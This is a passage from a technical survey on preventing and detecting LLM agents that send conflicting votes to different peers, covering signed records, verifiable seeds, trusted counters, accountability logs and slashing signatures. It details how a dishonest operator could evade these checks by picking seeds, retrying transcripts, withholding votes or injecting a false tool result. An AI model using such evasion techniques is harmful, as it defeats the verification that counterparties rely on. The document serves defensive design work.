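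If the operator instead writes C's "ready" himself and A votes "commit" because of it, that is evasion. An enclave that checks its peers' signatures can block this, but the operator can still withhold, delay or repeat genuine messages.

Whether conflicting votes count as evasion also depends on how much the protocol leaves open. As long as A may use any seed, temperature and system prompt, the protocol could have produced either "commit" or "abort". If the protocol prescribed all three, only one vote would be possible on a given transcript, apart from rounding differences. Signing "abort" when the prescribed inputs yield "commit" would then be evasion in the broader sense of sending a message that the protocol could not have produced, and anyone with those inputs and the weights could show it.

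Whether A is faulty also depends on which protocol we judge it by. Suppose A's software asks the model for a vote to send to B and later, in the same transcript, for a vote to send to C. One unbroken run can then contain "commit" followed by "abort". A has still followed its own program, because the program sends whatever the model writes and the history of the first vote is the beginning of the history of the second. But A has violated the purchase protocol, which allows one vote in slot 12. Attestation shows that A ran its program, but it doesn't show that the program implements the purchase protocol, and a program that passes on a language model's free choices probably doesn't.

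### When two messages conflict

Sending different messages to different peers is normal. Agent A may make private offers to B and C, or explain one decision to B in terms of delivery dates and to C in terms of invoices. A rule that treated every difference as equivocation would make most business impossible.

Slots can separate messages that may differ between peers from messages that must not, if the designers label them accordingly. The slot for a private offer can include the recipient, such as "round 3, offer to B", while the slot for a vote does not, such as "round 3, vote". Two messages from A conflict if both are valid for the same slot and their content differs. An offer of 90 to B and one of 95 to C are therefore compatible, but "commit" to B and "abort" to C conflict because they share a slot. B must also reject any vote that arrives in a private slot, or A could avoid a conflict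 by putting each vote in a different slot.

The history-based definition from Civit and colleagues gives the same result. In their model every message has exactly one receiver, so "commit" to B and "commit" to C count as two different messages, and a difference between messages cannot by itself be the fault. Sending two messages is a fault when no single correct run could include both, which is true of two opposite votes but not of two private offers.

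The formal definition of non-equivocation requires m = m′, which for a computer means that the two messages match byte for byte. On free text, this test can reject messages that agree and accept messages that conflict. For example, if A writes "Go ahead" to B and "You have our approval" to C, the bytes differ but the decision is the same.

The opposite error, in which identical messages mean different things to their recipients, is harder to notice. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to "flag high-risk cases". One agent may take "high-risk" to include any concern and another only severe ones, and each believes it is enforcing the policy. Different system prompts can cause this even when both agents started from the same model. In the experiment with the Reddit disputes, both parties could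 receive the verdict "not at fault", which cleared a different person each time. A dishonest A could exploit such ambiguity by sending B and C the same message, knowing that they will act on it in opposite ways, and no check for equivocation would detect this.

It is difficult to build a test that compares messages by meaning. Xu and Ounis (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, studied committees of agents that each submit a verdict with a written rationale. They used a language model trained for the purpose to turn each submission into a vector, so that the angle between two vectors measures how much the submissions differ in meaning. Their protocol accepted submissions within 0.65 radians of a central one. Honest agents with the same verdict were often farther apart than that, and a tenth of them were more than 0.99 radians from the honest centre. Attackers who kept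 the honest verdict and corrupted only the reasoning had median distances of 0.58 to 0.85 radians. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest submissions, the method caught at most 8% of the attacks, while a simpler comparison of wording caught between 38% and 80%.

These attacks are subtler than swapping "commit" for "abort", and Xu and Ounis compared submissions from different agents, not two messages from one sender. The same difficulty applies to one sender's messages, because two honest paraphrases can be further apart than a message and a harmfully altered version of it. A stricter output format made the attacks stand out by reducing the spread among honest agents about twentyfold while leaving the attackers' displacement unchanged.

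A test of meaning has another weakness when peers need to prove misconduct to each other. If the judge is a language model, its answer depends on its prompt and seed, so two honest judges may disagree about whether A's messages conflict, and the evidence is no longer transferable. Xu and Ounis needed their vector calculation to give byte-identical results on every machine, and they call that assumption the weakest link in their guarantee of agreement. Their comparison of wording is exactly deterministic, so it does not need that assumption.

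Schoenegger and colleagues propose certifying the vocabulary in advance. Two agents judge the same events, and a term enters the shared vocabulary only if they rarely contradict each other about it. In simulations where one agent's usage had drifted moderately, restricting the agents to certified terms cut disagreement from 7.4% to 2.1%, although on average fewer than three of the six terms passed. With fine-tuned language models on a content-moderation task, disagreement fell by 51%. The method assumes that agents answer sincerely during the audit, so it is better suited to accidental misunderstandings than to deliberate deception.

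For votes, a plainer solution is to put the decision in a separate field that admits only "commit" or "abort" and compare that field byte by byte. The recipients' software then determines what the two words mean, releasing the goods on "commit" and holding them on "abort". A can put its explanation in a second field and word it differently for each peer, but this is safe only if the explanation cannot affect what the recipient does. B is also a language-model agent, and if its model reads "commit" followed by a request to hold the goods until further notice, it may well hold them. The designers therefore have to either let ordinary code act on the vote without consulting the model, or treat the explanation as part of the vote and require the same text for everyone.

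## What each message must be bound to

A separate field for the vote lets B and C see whether two messages from A conflict, but A's operator can still produce both. We can work out what A's signature must cover by starting with a bare "commit" or "abort" and adding a field to block each way the operator could still get a second valid vote.

### The model and its settings

If A signs only the word, the operator can type it himself. The record therefore needs a hash of the weights and a hash of the program that runs them. Without the first, the operator could load a copy of the model that he has fine-tuned to approve everything. Without the second, he could run the right weights in a program that replaces the model's answer with its own.

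The record also has to fix the decoding policy, because an operator who controls the temperature can turn the earlier "abort", drawn with a random number of 0.82, into a "commit". It has to fix the limit on reasoning length too, because a model that must vote after 50 tokens may vote differently from one that gets 5,000.

The policy should also cover shortcuts in the serving software. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens at a time and the large model accepts or rejects them. These extra steps can use up random numbers, so the same seed may produce a different text. Karvonen and colleagues, who check outputs by rerunning the model with the same random numbers, did not test their method on speculative decoding, but they expect each implementation to need a slightly different check and perhaps extra recorded data. They also did not test constrained decoding, which forces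 the output into a given format. A vote field that allows only "commit" or "abort" may well use constrained decoding, so the record should specify how it is applied.

### Who chooses the seed

Recording the seed is of little use if the operator can choose it, because he can pick one seed that yields "commit" for B and another that yields "abort" for C.

B can protect itself by sending A a nonce from which A's enclave must derive the seed. B then knows that the operator did not pick the seed, provided the operator controls no other input to the calculation. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving what a model computed, derives its seed from a client's nonce and hashes of the weights and the prompt. This suits a client that wants an honest answer to its own question. In a vote, however, C also sends a nonce, so B and C get valid answers from different draws, which can conflict even if everyone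 is honest. B can also cheat if it knows A's weights and transcript, by running the model itself with different nonces and sending one that produces the vote it wants.

A seed derived only from the session and slot, for instance by hashing the two, is the same for every recipient, and nobody can choose it. But anyone can compute it in advance, so a peer with a copy of A's model could predict how A would vote in slot 12 and adjust its own messages to change the result. *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009), which describes a method for making random choices checkable, gives a similar example from billing. Some internet providers sample traffic to calculate a customer's bill. Customers want to verify that the sampling was random, but if they could predict it, they could hold back their traffic whenever a sample was due.

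A verifiable random function gives A a seed that others can check but not predict. *RFC 9381* (Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues, 2023) specifies several such functions. A holds a secret key, and everyone knows the matching public key. The procedure for slot 12 is as follows.

1. A's enclave applies the function to the session and slot, using the secret key, and obtains a proof π.
2. A fixed calculation turns π into the seed r.
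3. A sends π along with its vote.
4. B and C check π against the public key, the session and the slot, and calculate the same r from it.

The important property is uniqueness, which means that nobody can find valid proofs of two different outputs for the same public key and input. An output also looks random to anyone who lacks the secret key and has not seen its proof, so publishing the seed for slot 12 does not reveal the seed for slot 13.

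If the operator can generate the key himself, he may try to choose the seed by creating thousands of key pairs before the session, working out the slot 12 seed under each, and registering the pair whose seed he likes best. Some of the functions in the standard do not guarantee uniqueness if the owner generated the key dishonestly. Goldberg and colleagues also describe a stronger property, which only some of the functions have, that makes outputs look random however the owner made the key, as long as the input is unpredictable. The group can make the input unpredictable by registering all keys before drawing a random session number.

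CSAR includes a way to draw such a number. Each participant picks a random value and sends only its hash. Once everyone has signed the full set of hashes, the participants reveal their values and combine them bit by bit. Nobody can change a value after seeing the others, so one honest participant is enough to make the result random. However, the last participant to reveal sees the result before the others and can quit without revealing their value.

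CSAR derives each participant's random numbers in a chain from this common start. Only the owner can compute the next link, but anyone can check it against the previous one. Backes and colleagues measured 19 microseconds to generate a number and about 6 to check it. They considered verifiable random functions too slow for their purpose, and too weak because the functions may lose some guarantees if a dishonest owner publishes information about its seed. A verifiable random function seems more convenient for numbered votes, though, since a recipient can check slot 12 without having seen slots 1 to 11.

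### Binding the transcript and checking it

Even when the model, settings and seed are fixed, the operator can still change the model's input. Adding the transcript's hash to the record prevents the operator from later claiming that a different transcript was used, but not from trying several transcripts before A signs.

How easily he succeeds depends on the seed rule. If the seed depends on the transcript, an extra space in the prompt gives him a fresh draw, and he can keep adding spaces until he gets the vote he wants. If it depends only on the session and slot, the random number stays at 0.82 whatever he adds, so he has to find wording that raises the probability of "commit" from 0.7 to above 0.82. This rule protects less well if A reasons before it votes, because one changed word early in the reasoning can alter everything after it.

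It is safer to fix the transcript before anyone knows the seed. *VeriLLM* (2025), a framework for checking model outputs on decentralised networks, uses this order for its audits. Each node first posts a commitment to its calculations, and a hash of all the commitments then determines which positions the auditors check, so no node can prepare only those positions. A's enclave could similarly record the hash of one transcript for slot 12, reject any other transcript for that slot, and only then compute the seed.

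The hash commits A to a transcript but does not let B check the vote. To confirm that the transcript leads to "commit", B needs the transcript itself, which may contain the broker's margin and C's confidential terms. The hash alone can reveal a short or predictable transcript, because B can hash guesses and look for a match. A can prevent this by adding random characters before hashing, as long as they do not affect the seed.

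Backes, Fiore and Mohammadi (2013), in *Privacy-Preserving Accountable Computation*, argue that checking a calculation by repeating it inevitably exposes private data, such as business secrets and secret keys. They instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that the calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. Randomness makes this harder because the proof must also show that the random numbers are genuine. They knew of no hash function that both allowed efficient proofs and behaved enough like an ideal source of randomness, so they settled for a weaker guarantee than CSAR's, under which the numbers look random only to those who do not know the seed.

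Proofs about language models can also disclose more than a company would like. In *Sable*, the checker needs every prompt and answer in a batch of texts, and the proof reveals some of the intermediate values. A batch therefore has to come from a single client or go to a checker who is allowed to see all of it.

With an attested enclave, B does not have to see the transcript. B can rely on the hardware to show that the program produced this vote from a transcript with this hash. But B still does not know whether A used the right transcript.

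The same seed and transcript always produce the same vote, apart from rounding differences, but B and C have to know that A used the same transcript for both of them. They could compare the hashes they received, but then they might as well compare the votes. The protocol could instead prescribe the transcript, for example as all the messages that members sent before a deadline, in a fixed order. But if C's "ready" reaches A just before the deadline and B just after it, the group has to agree on whether that message counts. Agreeing on a list of messages and their order is as much an agreement problem as deciding whether to commit, and the group would have to solve it before it could use A's vote.

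### The finished record

Even if the record covers everything that determines the text, the operator can take A's "abort" from yesterday's purchase and deliver it to C today. The record therefore needs the session and the slot number. It also needs the vote itself, since otherwise the operator could attach a different vote to a genuine record. A then signs all the fields together, using a signature that every member can check, so that B can show C what A sent. The complete record is

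ρ = (A, s, k, h(P), h(W), D, r, π, h(x), y)

where A identifies the sender, s is the session, k the slot, P the program, W the weights, D the decoding policy, r the seed, π its proof, x the transcript, y the message, and h a hash function. A sends ρ with a signature from the key that the group has registered for it. Three conditions have to hold:

- π proves that r is A's seed for session s and slot k.
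- y = F(W, x, r), where F is the program P running with the decoding policy D.
- If A's signatures on ρ and ρ′ are both valid and the two records have the same s and k, then ρ = ρ′.

The last condition is non-equivocation, applied to the whole record, and an ordinary signing key cannot enforce it.

### Trusted logs and counters

*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) proposed enforcing this condition with a trusted log that A can add to but not rewrite. The "append" operation puts a value in the next free slot. "Lookup" returns a signed statement of what a slot contains, and "end" returns one for the latest entry. Whoever asks supplies a nonce, so A cannot pass off an old statement as current. "Truncate" deletes old entries to save space, and "advance" skips slots.

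Once A has logged "commit" in slot 12, no lookup of that slot will return "abort". B and C therefore cannot get conflicting votes, even if they never contact each other. But they must know in advance which log and key belong to A, since A could otherwise keep one log for B and another for C.

Each entry also has a running digest. If vₖ is the value in slot k, the digest is

dₖ = h(k, vₖ, dₖ₋₁)

so it depends on every earlier entry. If B and C hold the same digest for slot 12, A has normally committed to the same history for both. The exception is "advance", which lets A supply a digest of its own and so break the link to earlier entries.

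Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009), in *TrInc*, showed that a counter and a key are enough, so the log itself can sit in ordinary memory. Their device, called a trinket, is small enough to connect by USB. Ben-David and Nayak give a simplified interface with two functions, Attest and CheckAttestation. Suppose the last number A's trinket signed was 11.

1. A's program calls Attest(12, "commit").
2. The trinket checks that 12 is higher than every number it has already used. If not, it returns nothing.
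3. The trinket signs the previous number, the new number and the message, which gives (11, 12, "commit").
4. It sets its counter to 12 and returns the signed statement, which A attaches to its vote.
5. B and C each call CheckAttestation to confirm that the statement came from A's trinket.

If the operator now calls Attest(12, "abort"), the device returns no attestation. He can call Attest(13, "abort"), but the result is (12, 13, "abort"), which C will not accept as a vote for slot 12. The actual device takes a hash of the message rather than the message itself, and it has several counters, so A could use one for votes and another for transcripts.

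The previous number shows what A has skipped. A statement with the numbers 11 and 14 uses up 12, 13 and 14, so anyone who sees it knows that A can no longer vote in slot 12 or 13. If A loses power after the counter has moved but before the program has saved the signed statement, B and C may suspect A of hiding a vote. Levin and colleagues therefore have the trinket store its most recent statements so that an honest A can retrieve them.

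Other counters assign the number themselves. *Making Speculative BFT Resilient with Trusted Monotonic Counters* describes one that adds 1 at every call and signs the new number together with the message. An operator could get "commit" signed with number 12 and "abort" with number 13, then send "commit" to B and "abort" to C. C can detect this only from the missing number 12, so it has to check for gaps and obtain the missing message before acting. In that paper's protocol, a replica that finds a gap asks the leader for the missing messages and calls for a new leader if they do not arrive in time.

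The trusted part can hardly be smaller than a trinket. If it has to sign n messages but has fewer than n possible states, it must sign two different messages in the same state, so it keeps no trace of the earlier one. An operator could exploit this to get inconsistent statements. The device therefore needs at least log₂ n bits of memory, or 20 bits for a million messages, as well as a key.

*TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) puts the counters on a programmable network card. The paper reports 2,114 lines of trusted code, compared with about 2.3 million when a protected virtual machine contains the operating system and the whole application. An automated prover verified the counter's behaviour in a formal model of the design. On a real card, one attestation took 23 microseconds, a negligible delay for a language-model agent. But the card keeps separate counters for each connection,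 so A could presumably send "commit" to B and "abort" to C, both as message number 12. To prevent equivocation, A has to create one attested message and send it to everyone.

Both devices can authenticate messages with shared secret keys, which is faster than using digital signatures. Message authentication codes made with such keys are not normally transferable, but here they are, because the key stays inside the trusted devices. Any device that holds the key can check a code, and no operator can forge one. In TrInc, however, everyone has to trust the administrator who creates the key.

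A trinket works the same way regardless of where the vote comes from. Even if A ran an unattested model, or an employee typed in the votes, B and C would never accept two different votes for slot 12. A counter and a transferable signature therefore prevent equivocation without attesting the model.

Without the counter, the other fields do not stop A from sending conflicting votes. The operator can run A twice for slot 12 with the prescribed seed and withhold C's "ready" from one run. This gives him two complete records that differ only in the transcript's hash and the vote. If he sends one to B and the other to C, each can verify the record they receive. The weights, settings, seed and transcript limit which vote A can send, but they do not limit A to one vote unless everyone already agrees on the transcript.

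A counter also prevents contradictions only within what A attests. Levin and colleagues illustrate this with BitTorrent, in which peers exchange pieces of a file and can gain by hiding which pieces they have. Suppose each peer attests the number of pieces it has received and a list of them. Mallory receives piece a and attests to Alice that her one piece is a. She then receives b from Bob and c from Charlie and attests to both that her two pieces are b and c. She has made only one statement for each number, but she has hidden piece a from Bob and Charlie. Levin and colleagues prevent this by also including in each attestation the piece the peer has just received. An agent could cheat in the same way if it attested its vote in each slot but not the messages that led to that vote.

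### Replaying the sender's history

The conversion by Clement and colleagues prevents this by attaching the sender's past to every message. With each message m, the sender A includes its current number k, the set R of everything it has received and the set S of everything it has sent. It passes all four through the non-equivocation mechanism and signs them.

1. It checks the signature, and checks that k matches the number of steps in R and S.
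2. It checks that all the messages in R and S are authentic.
3. It starts a fresh copy of A's program, feeds it the messages in R, and compares the results with S.
4. It applies the same checks to every message in R, since those messages come with histories of their own.
5. It accepts m only if all the checks succeed.

The result is a prefix rule. If two correct recipients accept messages from A, then the histories behind those messages are either identical or one is the beginning of the other. Delivering A's messages in the order sent would not be enough, because if B gets only "commit" and C gets only "abort", neither sees anything out of order.

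The prefix rule also exposes the forked histories that a counter alone would allow, in which A relies on C's "ready" in its slot 4 message to B but denies it in its slot 5 message to C. With the replay construction, the slot 5 message must include the slot 4 message, whose history contains C's "ready". C would see that the histories contradict each other and reject the slot 5 message.

A can still make B and C different private offers, because the history behind C's offer contains A's offer to B and continues from there. The disadvantage is that C learns what A offered B.

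Replay breaks down if A draws fresh random numbers for each run, as protocols that toss coins do, because B may then conclude that an honest A was faulty. Backes and colleagues describe this problem in PeerReview, an earlier system in which witnesses replay each participant's log. Giantsidi and colleagues, who adapted the conversion for their network card, exclude non-deterministic systems. According to Levin and colleagues, another system, Nysiad, treats random events as inputs, which requires changes to the protocol. For a language model, treating random events as inputs means recording the seed in R, and the seed must also follow a rule that recipients can check.

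Clement and colleagues call full replay "not a practical strategy" and suggest that recipients reuse earlier checks and agree on checkpoints from which to continue. Even then, replaying language models would take a lot of computation. In a group of seven, each agent would have to run its own model and rerun the other six, so a round would take 49 model runs instead of 7. Each agent would also need every other agent's weights and private context.

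Giantsidi and colleagues avoid replaying the full history by having each recipient track the state the sender should be in. Their example is a replicated counter, whose state is one number per participant. This is unlikely to work for a language model, because a peer generally cannot tell what the model will write without running it. An attested enclave seems more practical. It can check the signatures on A's inputs and run the model once, and the other agents rely on the hardware instead of repeating the work. But if they never replay anything, they have no independent way to notice that the hardware has failed.

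### What the operator can still do in slot 12

Suppose the three companies use the full record for their purchase. They have registered A's keys, drawn a session number, and fixed the program, the weights and a temperature of 1. Both "ready" reports arrive, and A's enclave records the hash of the transcript and then derives the seed. The random number is 0.82, so the model votes "abort", and the enclave obtains the counter's signature on the record for slot 12.

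The operator wanted to send "commit" to B. If he reruns the model, he gets "abort" again, apart from rounding differences. If he uses another model or a lower temperature, B will see the change in the record. He cannot add a note to the prompt encouraging "commit", because the enclave has already fixed the transcript. Even if he got a "commit" some other way, the counter would not sign it for slot 12. Unless he can reset the counter or clone the enclave, B and C will receive either "abort" or nothing.

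Sending nothing can do as much damage as sending a conflicting vote. Suppose the random number had been 0.40 and A had voted "commit". The operator could deliver the vote to B and withhold it from C. B would release the goods, but C, having received no vote, would not pay. B can reduce this risk by forwarding A's signed vote to C and waiting for confirmation before releasing the goods.

C can also send A's trinket a nonce and ask for its current number. If the answer is 12, C knows that A has used slot 12 and that C itself may have missed a vote. But the request goes through A's operator, who can ignore it, and C cannot distinguish that from a slow network.

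If the protocol moves on to slot 13 whenever A misses slot 12, the operator can again select votes by reading each one and withholding those he dislikes. Each slot has a new seed, so he will probably get an "abort" within a few slots. The protocol could instead count a missing vote as "abort", but then he could get an "abort" at any time by withholding the vote.

The operator can also deceive the model before the enclave fixes the transcript. B and C sign their reports, but a web page or account balance returned by a tool may be unsigned. If he inserts a false bank confirmation, A may vote "commit" because of it, and every field of the record will still be correct. Replay would not reveal this, because Clement and colleagues' construction assumes that inputs from outside the group are valid.

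A's model may also write something false without the operator's help. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that their log limits a host to one response per request "even if that response is undetectably faulty". If A tells both B and C that the goods are insured when they are not, the record can be valid in every respect, and B and C may both go through with the purchase because of the false statement.

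## Catching conflicting messages after they are sent

A trusted counter keeps A from signing both "commit" and "abort" for slot 12. Companies that have no such device, or don't trust the one in A's machine, can let A sign anything. B and C then compare the votes they received and punish A if the votes conflict. This approach, which researchers call accountability, needs only ordinary signatures, but B and C have to discover the conflict and be able to prove it to others.

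### What counts as proof

Civit and colleagues call a set of messages a proof of culpability if one sender, p, sent them all and the protocol has no run in which p is correct and sends them all. Such a set proves that p is faulty, and an arbiter needs only the messages, the protocol and p's public key to check it.

Suppose B holds a signed "commit" from A and C holds a signed "abort", and neither vote has a slot number. The two votes don't prove that A sent conflicting messages, because A may have been voting on two different purchases. Rerunning the model would not settle this, because an honest A could have sampled either vote.

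If both votes name the same session and slot 12, and the protocol allows one vote per slot, no correct run contains both, so the two signed votes are enough to prove a violation. The arbiter checks the signatures against A's registered key and confirms that the votes differ. He never runs the model, so he doesn't need the weights, the seed or the transcript, and rounding differences between machines cannot affect the verdict.

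The proof shows that someone used A's key twice, but not why. An operator who reran the enclave until he had both answers leaves the same evidence as a programmer who carelessly called the model once per recipient. It is probably simplest for the companies to agree in advance that A's owner is liable in both cases.

### Missing inputs and silence

Evasion, in which A votes without having received the messages its vote requires, is harder to prove. If A signs "commit" before C has reported "ready", B sees an ordinary vote. B can ask C about the report, but if no answer comes, B cannot tell whether C never sent the report or the network is delaying the reply.

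Civit and colleagues show that when delays have no limit, B can detect this only if A must attach C's signed "ready" to its vote. No correct agent would then send a "commit" without the attachment. The attachments can grow into a long chain. If C's report depended on a message from a bank, C must sign that message together with its report, or A could remove the bank's message and make C look guilty.

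Detecting equivocation is easier because it requires no attachments. Honest agents only have to forward every message they receive to everyone else, and eventually one of them will hold both conflicting votes.

In such a network, a missing message never proves that A is at fault, because it may still be on its way. A rule that permanently condemned agents for missing messages alone would sometimes condemn an honest agent with a bad connection.

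### Logs and witnesses

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, had already described a general accountability scheme, which works as follows.

1. Each participant keeps a log of everything it sends and receives. The hash of each entry also covers the entry before it.
2. A sender includes a signed hash of its latest log entry with each message, and the recipient returns one of its own.
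3. Recipients forward these signed hashes to the sender's witnesses, which are other participants assigned to watch it.
4. The witnesses ask the sender for the stretch of log that connects the hashes. A sender that keeps one log for B and another for C cannot produce a single chain containing both hashes.
5. The witnesses replay the log on a reference copy of the sender's software and compare the results.

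As Backes and colleagues pointed out, the replay can wrongly flag an agent that makes random choices. The fourth step still works for such an agent because it only compares hashes, but it misses some conflicts. A could record "commit" to B and then "abort" to C in a single, consistent log. The replay would expose this if A were a deterministic program that should send both peers the same vote, but if A samples its outputs, both votes may look like possible draws. The witnesses therefore also need the rule of one vote per slot, which lets them find the conflict by reading the log.

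Under PeerReview, honest participants can only suspect a participant that does not answer. They may stop dealing with it until it responds, but they never obtain final proof. Civit and colleagues regard this as the scheme's main weakness, since some malicious participants remain suspects forever. The scheme also needs at least one honest witness for each faulty participant. If the witnesses must catch every fault, the number of messages grows with the square of the group's size. Haeberlen and colleagues found that this limited the scheme to hundreds of participants, which is still enough for seven companies.

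### Leaving equivocation as the only way to cause harm

Civit and colleagues make evasion harmless, so nobody has to prove it. Their transformation adds two requirements to almost any protocol for reaching a decision in a network without known delay limits. First, a sender must number each message, attach everything it has received since its previous one, and broadcast the message and attachments to the whole group. Second, recipients may act on a message only after validating the sender's earlier messages and all the attachments, and checking that a correct sender would have sent this message at this point. An evasive message fails these checks, so recipients do not act on it.

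If honest participants still reach incompatible decisions, the cause must be equivocation, which is proved by two different messages with the same number from the same sender. Every honest participant eventually obtains such proof against more members than the number of faulty members the original protocol could tolerate. In a group of ten that tolerates three, that is at least four members. This guarantee holds no matter how many members are faulty.

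The broadcasts multiply communication by a factor that grows with the square of the group's size, and they triple message delays. Every member sees every message, which would expose A's private offers. The transformed protocol works only if fewer than a third of its members are faulty, so it needs a larger group than trusted counters do to tolerate the same number of faults.

Checking what a correct language-model sender would have sent could mean rerunning its model. The companies can avoid this by writing a looser protocol that lets A choose either vote once both "ready" reports have arrived. Recipients then check the attached reports and the slot number, and accept whichever vote the model produced.

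Gong, Camilo and colleagues (2025), in *Recover from Excessive Faults in Partially-Synchronous BFT SMR*, reduce the overhead factor from n² to n without adding rounds of communication. Their detection method works with up to n − 2 faulty members, which leaves only two honest ones who could disagree. They also describe how replicas can expel the faulty members and merge conflicting records without discarding all the work done since the split. When they added recovery to HotStuff, a well-known replication protocol, throughput with seven replicas did not change and delays rose by about 13%. But an honest replica may have to abandon a decision it had already accepted, which a database can do but B cannot once the goods have left the warehouse.

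### How recipients come to compare

The method that requires the fewest resources is gossip, in which recipients share the messages they have received with each other. Tomescu and Devadas warn in *Catena* that gossip can be slow or fail, because the network may delay messages indefinitely. A broker is especially well placed to prevent gossip, because if B and C know each other only through A, they may never compare votes.

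A public append-only log lets strangers check the same record. Certificate Transparency is a large example. Certificate authorities vouch that a public key belongs to a particular website, and public logs list the certificates they issue so that anyone can spot a second one for the same site. However, the server that runs the log can also equivocate, by showing B one version and C another. Many systems therefore settle for fork consistency, which means that a server that has shown two users different histories can never merge them again without detection. A single exchange between the two users also exposes the fork.

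Tomescu and Devadas use Bitcoin to prevent the log from splitting. Each log entry is a Bitcoin transaction that spends the output of the previous entry. To create a second version of an entry, the server would have to spend the same output twice, which Bitcoin's miners prevent unless an attacker controls a large share of their computing power. B and C must start from the same first transaction. They then need only a 600-byte proof for each entry and the headers of Bitcoin's blocks. When the system came out, the headers took up about 35 megabytes, while the full blockchain took up almost 90 gigabytes.

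A could post its vote to the log, and B and C could refuse to act on any vote that isn't there. Both would then see the same entries before anyone released goods or money. A could still post "commit" for slot 12 and later "abort" for the same slot, so B and C would also need a rule that the first entry counts. This prevents conflicts without special hardware, but it is slow. The log accepts one entry about every ten minutes, and readers should wait an hour before relying on it. Tomescu and Devadas put the fee at 7 to 12 cents per entry. An hour's wait may be acceptable for closing a large purchase, but hardly for each round of a negotiation.

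### Signatures that punish the signer

Proof that A sent conflicting messages is of little use if A faces no consequences. Poettering and Stebila (2015), in *Double-authentication-preventing signatures*, build a penalty into the signature itself. The signer signs a subject and a message together. If it signs two different messages for the same subject, anyone can use the two signatures to forge its signature from then on. For A, the subject would be the session and slot, and the message would be the vote.

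Poettering and Stebila were thinking of certificate authorities that receive a government order to issue a second certificate for someone else's website. An authority that used these signatures could argue in court that complying would let the targeted party issue any certificate it liked.

Ruffing, Kate and Schröder, in *Liar, Liar, Coins on Fire!*, obtain a similar effect, and a toy version of their calculation shows how the key leaks. Let A's secret key be α = 3, with all arithmetic modulo 11. Slot 12 has a fixed target of 6. To sign a vote x, A must supply a number r such that

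x + αr ≡ 6 (mod 11)

If "commit" is 2, then r = 5, and if "abort" is 7, then r = 7. B and C can check a vote against a scrambled form of the target but cannot recover the 6 itself, so one vote does not let them solve for α. With both votes they no longer need the target, because the two left-hand sides must be equal:

2 + 5α ≡ 7 + 7α (mod 11)

The only solution is α = 3, A's secret key. The real scheme uses 256-bit numbers and arranges the targets in a tree. Signing takes about 9 milliseconds and checking about 4, which is negligible compared with the time a call to a language model takes.

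The leaked key also controls a Bitcoin deposit that A has locked until a fixed date. If A equivocates before then, the beneficiary named in the deposit combines A's key with its own and takes the money. Otherwise, A gets the deposit back. Recipients must check the date, because A faces no penalty for conflicting votes signed after it. A can also leave the beneficiary open so that the first Bitcoin miner to claim the money gets it, which punishes A but does not compensate B.

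With such signatures, even an honest mistake can expose the signer's key. This happens if A's server restores an old backup and votes again in a slot it has already used. An honest signer may therefore have to keep a list of the subjects it has signed, and a careful owner might well install a trusted counter for protection.

Babylon, a blockchain system secured by Bitcoin deposits, uses this kind of signature. Babylon Labs' *EOTS Manager* explains that participants who vote on blocks commit in advance to a random value for each block height. Voting for two blocks at one height uses the same value twice, which exposes the voter's private key and leads to a penalty called slashing. The offender is also supposed to lose its voting power immediately. Zellic's audit finding *Slashed finality provider retaining voting power* describes a bug in the code that applied the penalty. An offender that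 the cryptography had correctly exposed could keep its voting power if it received new deposits in the same block.

### Punishment compared with prevention

Comparing votes combines well with the counter because it doesn't require trust in A's hardware, so it still works if A's operator finds a way to reset the counter. But if votes are only compared, punishment comes after B has released the goods. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that accountability is not enough where a fault does irreversible harm, such as a cash machine paying out money.

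B can avoid the loss by checking with C first. If messages between them always arrive within a minute, B can send C a copy of A's vote, hold the goods for two minutes, and cancel if C objects. Two minutes is enough for the copy to reach C and an objection to come back. Without a known limit on delays, B can't be sure that any wait is long enough.

Punishment also deters a sender only if it has something to lose. Poettering and Stebila describe two certificate authorities that had incidents in 2011. Comodo revoked the bad certificates and got some bad publicity, while DigiNotar lost browsers' trust and went bankrupt. An agent under a pseudonym may lose even less than Comodo did, since its operator can generate a new key and start again. PeerReview therefore requires identities that participants cannot easily replace.

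A deposit works even if A uses a pseudonym, provided it exceeds what A can gain before anyone compares votes. Ruffing and colleagues illustrate this with a bus company whose buses are offline all day and exchange records at night. A passenger could use the same digital credit on several buses before the company noticed, so they suggest a penalty of at least the price of a day ticket. Similarly, if A can promise the same goods to twenty buyers who compare records only overnight, its deposit has to exceed the profit from cheating all twenty.

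## Measurements of whether seed and transcript fix the text

Slot numbers and deposits work no matter how A arrives at its vote. Checking the longer record, with its weights, transcript and seed, is useful only if a rerun with the same inputs gives the same vote, and on ordinary servers it sometimes gives a different one. Researchers have measured how often reruns differ and how well a checker can tell harmless differences from cheating.

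### Rounding noise

At temperature zero, a model should produce the same text every time it is given the same prompt. Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by running one prompt 1,000 times through Qwen3-235B. The runs produced 80 different texts, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

The differences come from rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

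A model's scores come from long sums, and serving software splits these sums differently depending on the batch size, the number of requests it processes together. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so another user's request can change the rounding of A's scores. A different GPU type or software version can do the same. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, the other requests in the batch can also affect which subnetworks handle A's tokens.

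The shifts are tiny and change the chosen token only where two tokens are almost tied. But each new token becomes part of the transcript, so one change can alter the rest of the text. If a rerun picks the same token 99% of the time at each step, it reproduces a 100-token text with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and a 500-token text less than 1% of the time.

The formula y = F(W, x, r) therefore leaves out an input, the batch. A's operator controls the batch because he decides which other requests run alongside A's. He can rerun A with the same weights, transcript and seed but a different batch, and may get a different vote.

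Engineers can remove much of this noise with batch-invariant kernels, which are small GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. These kernels give identical results as long as the model, software and device stay the same, so a checker can rerun the model once and compare the words. Seven companies with different machines would not meet that condition, and Karvonen and colleagues expect such groups will still need statistical checks.

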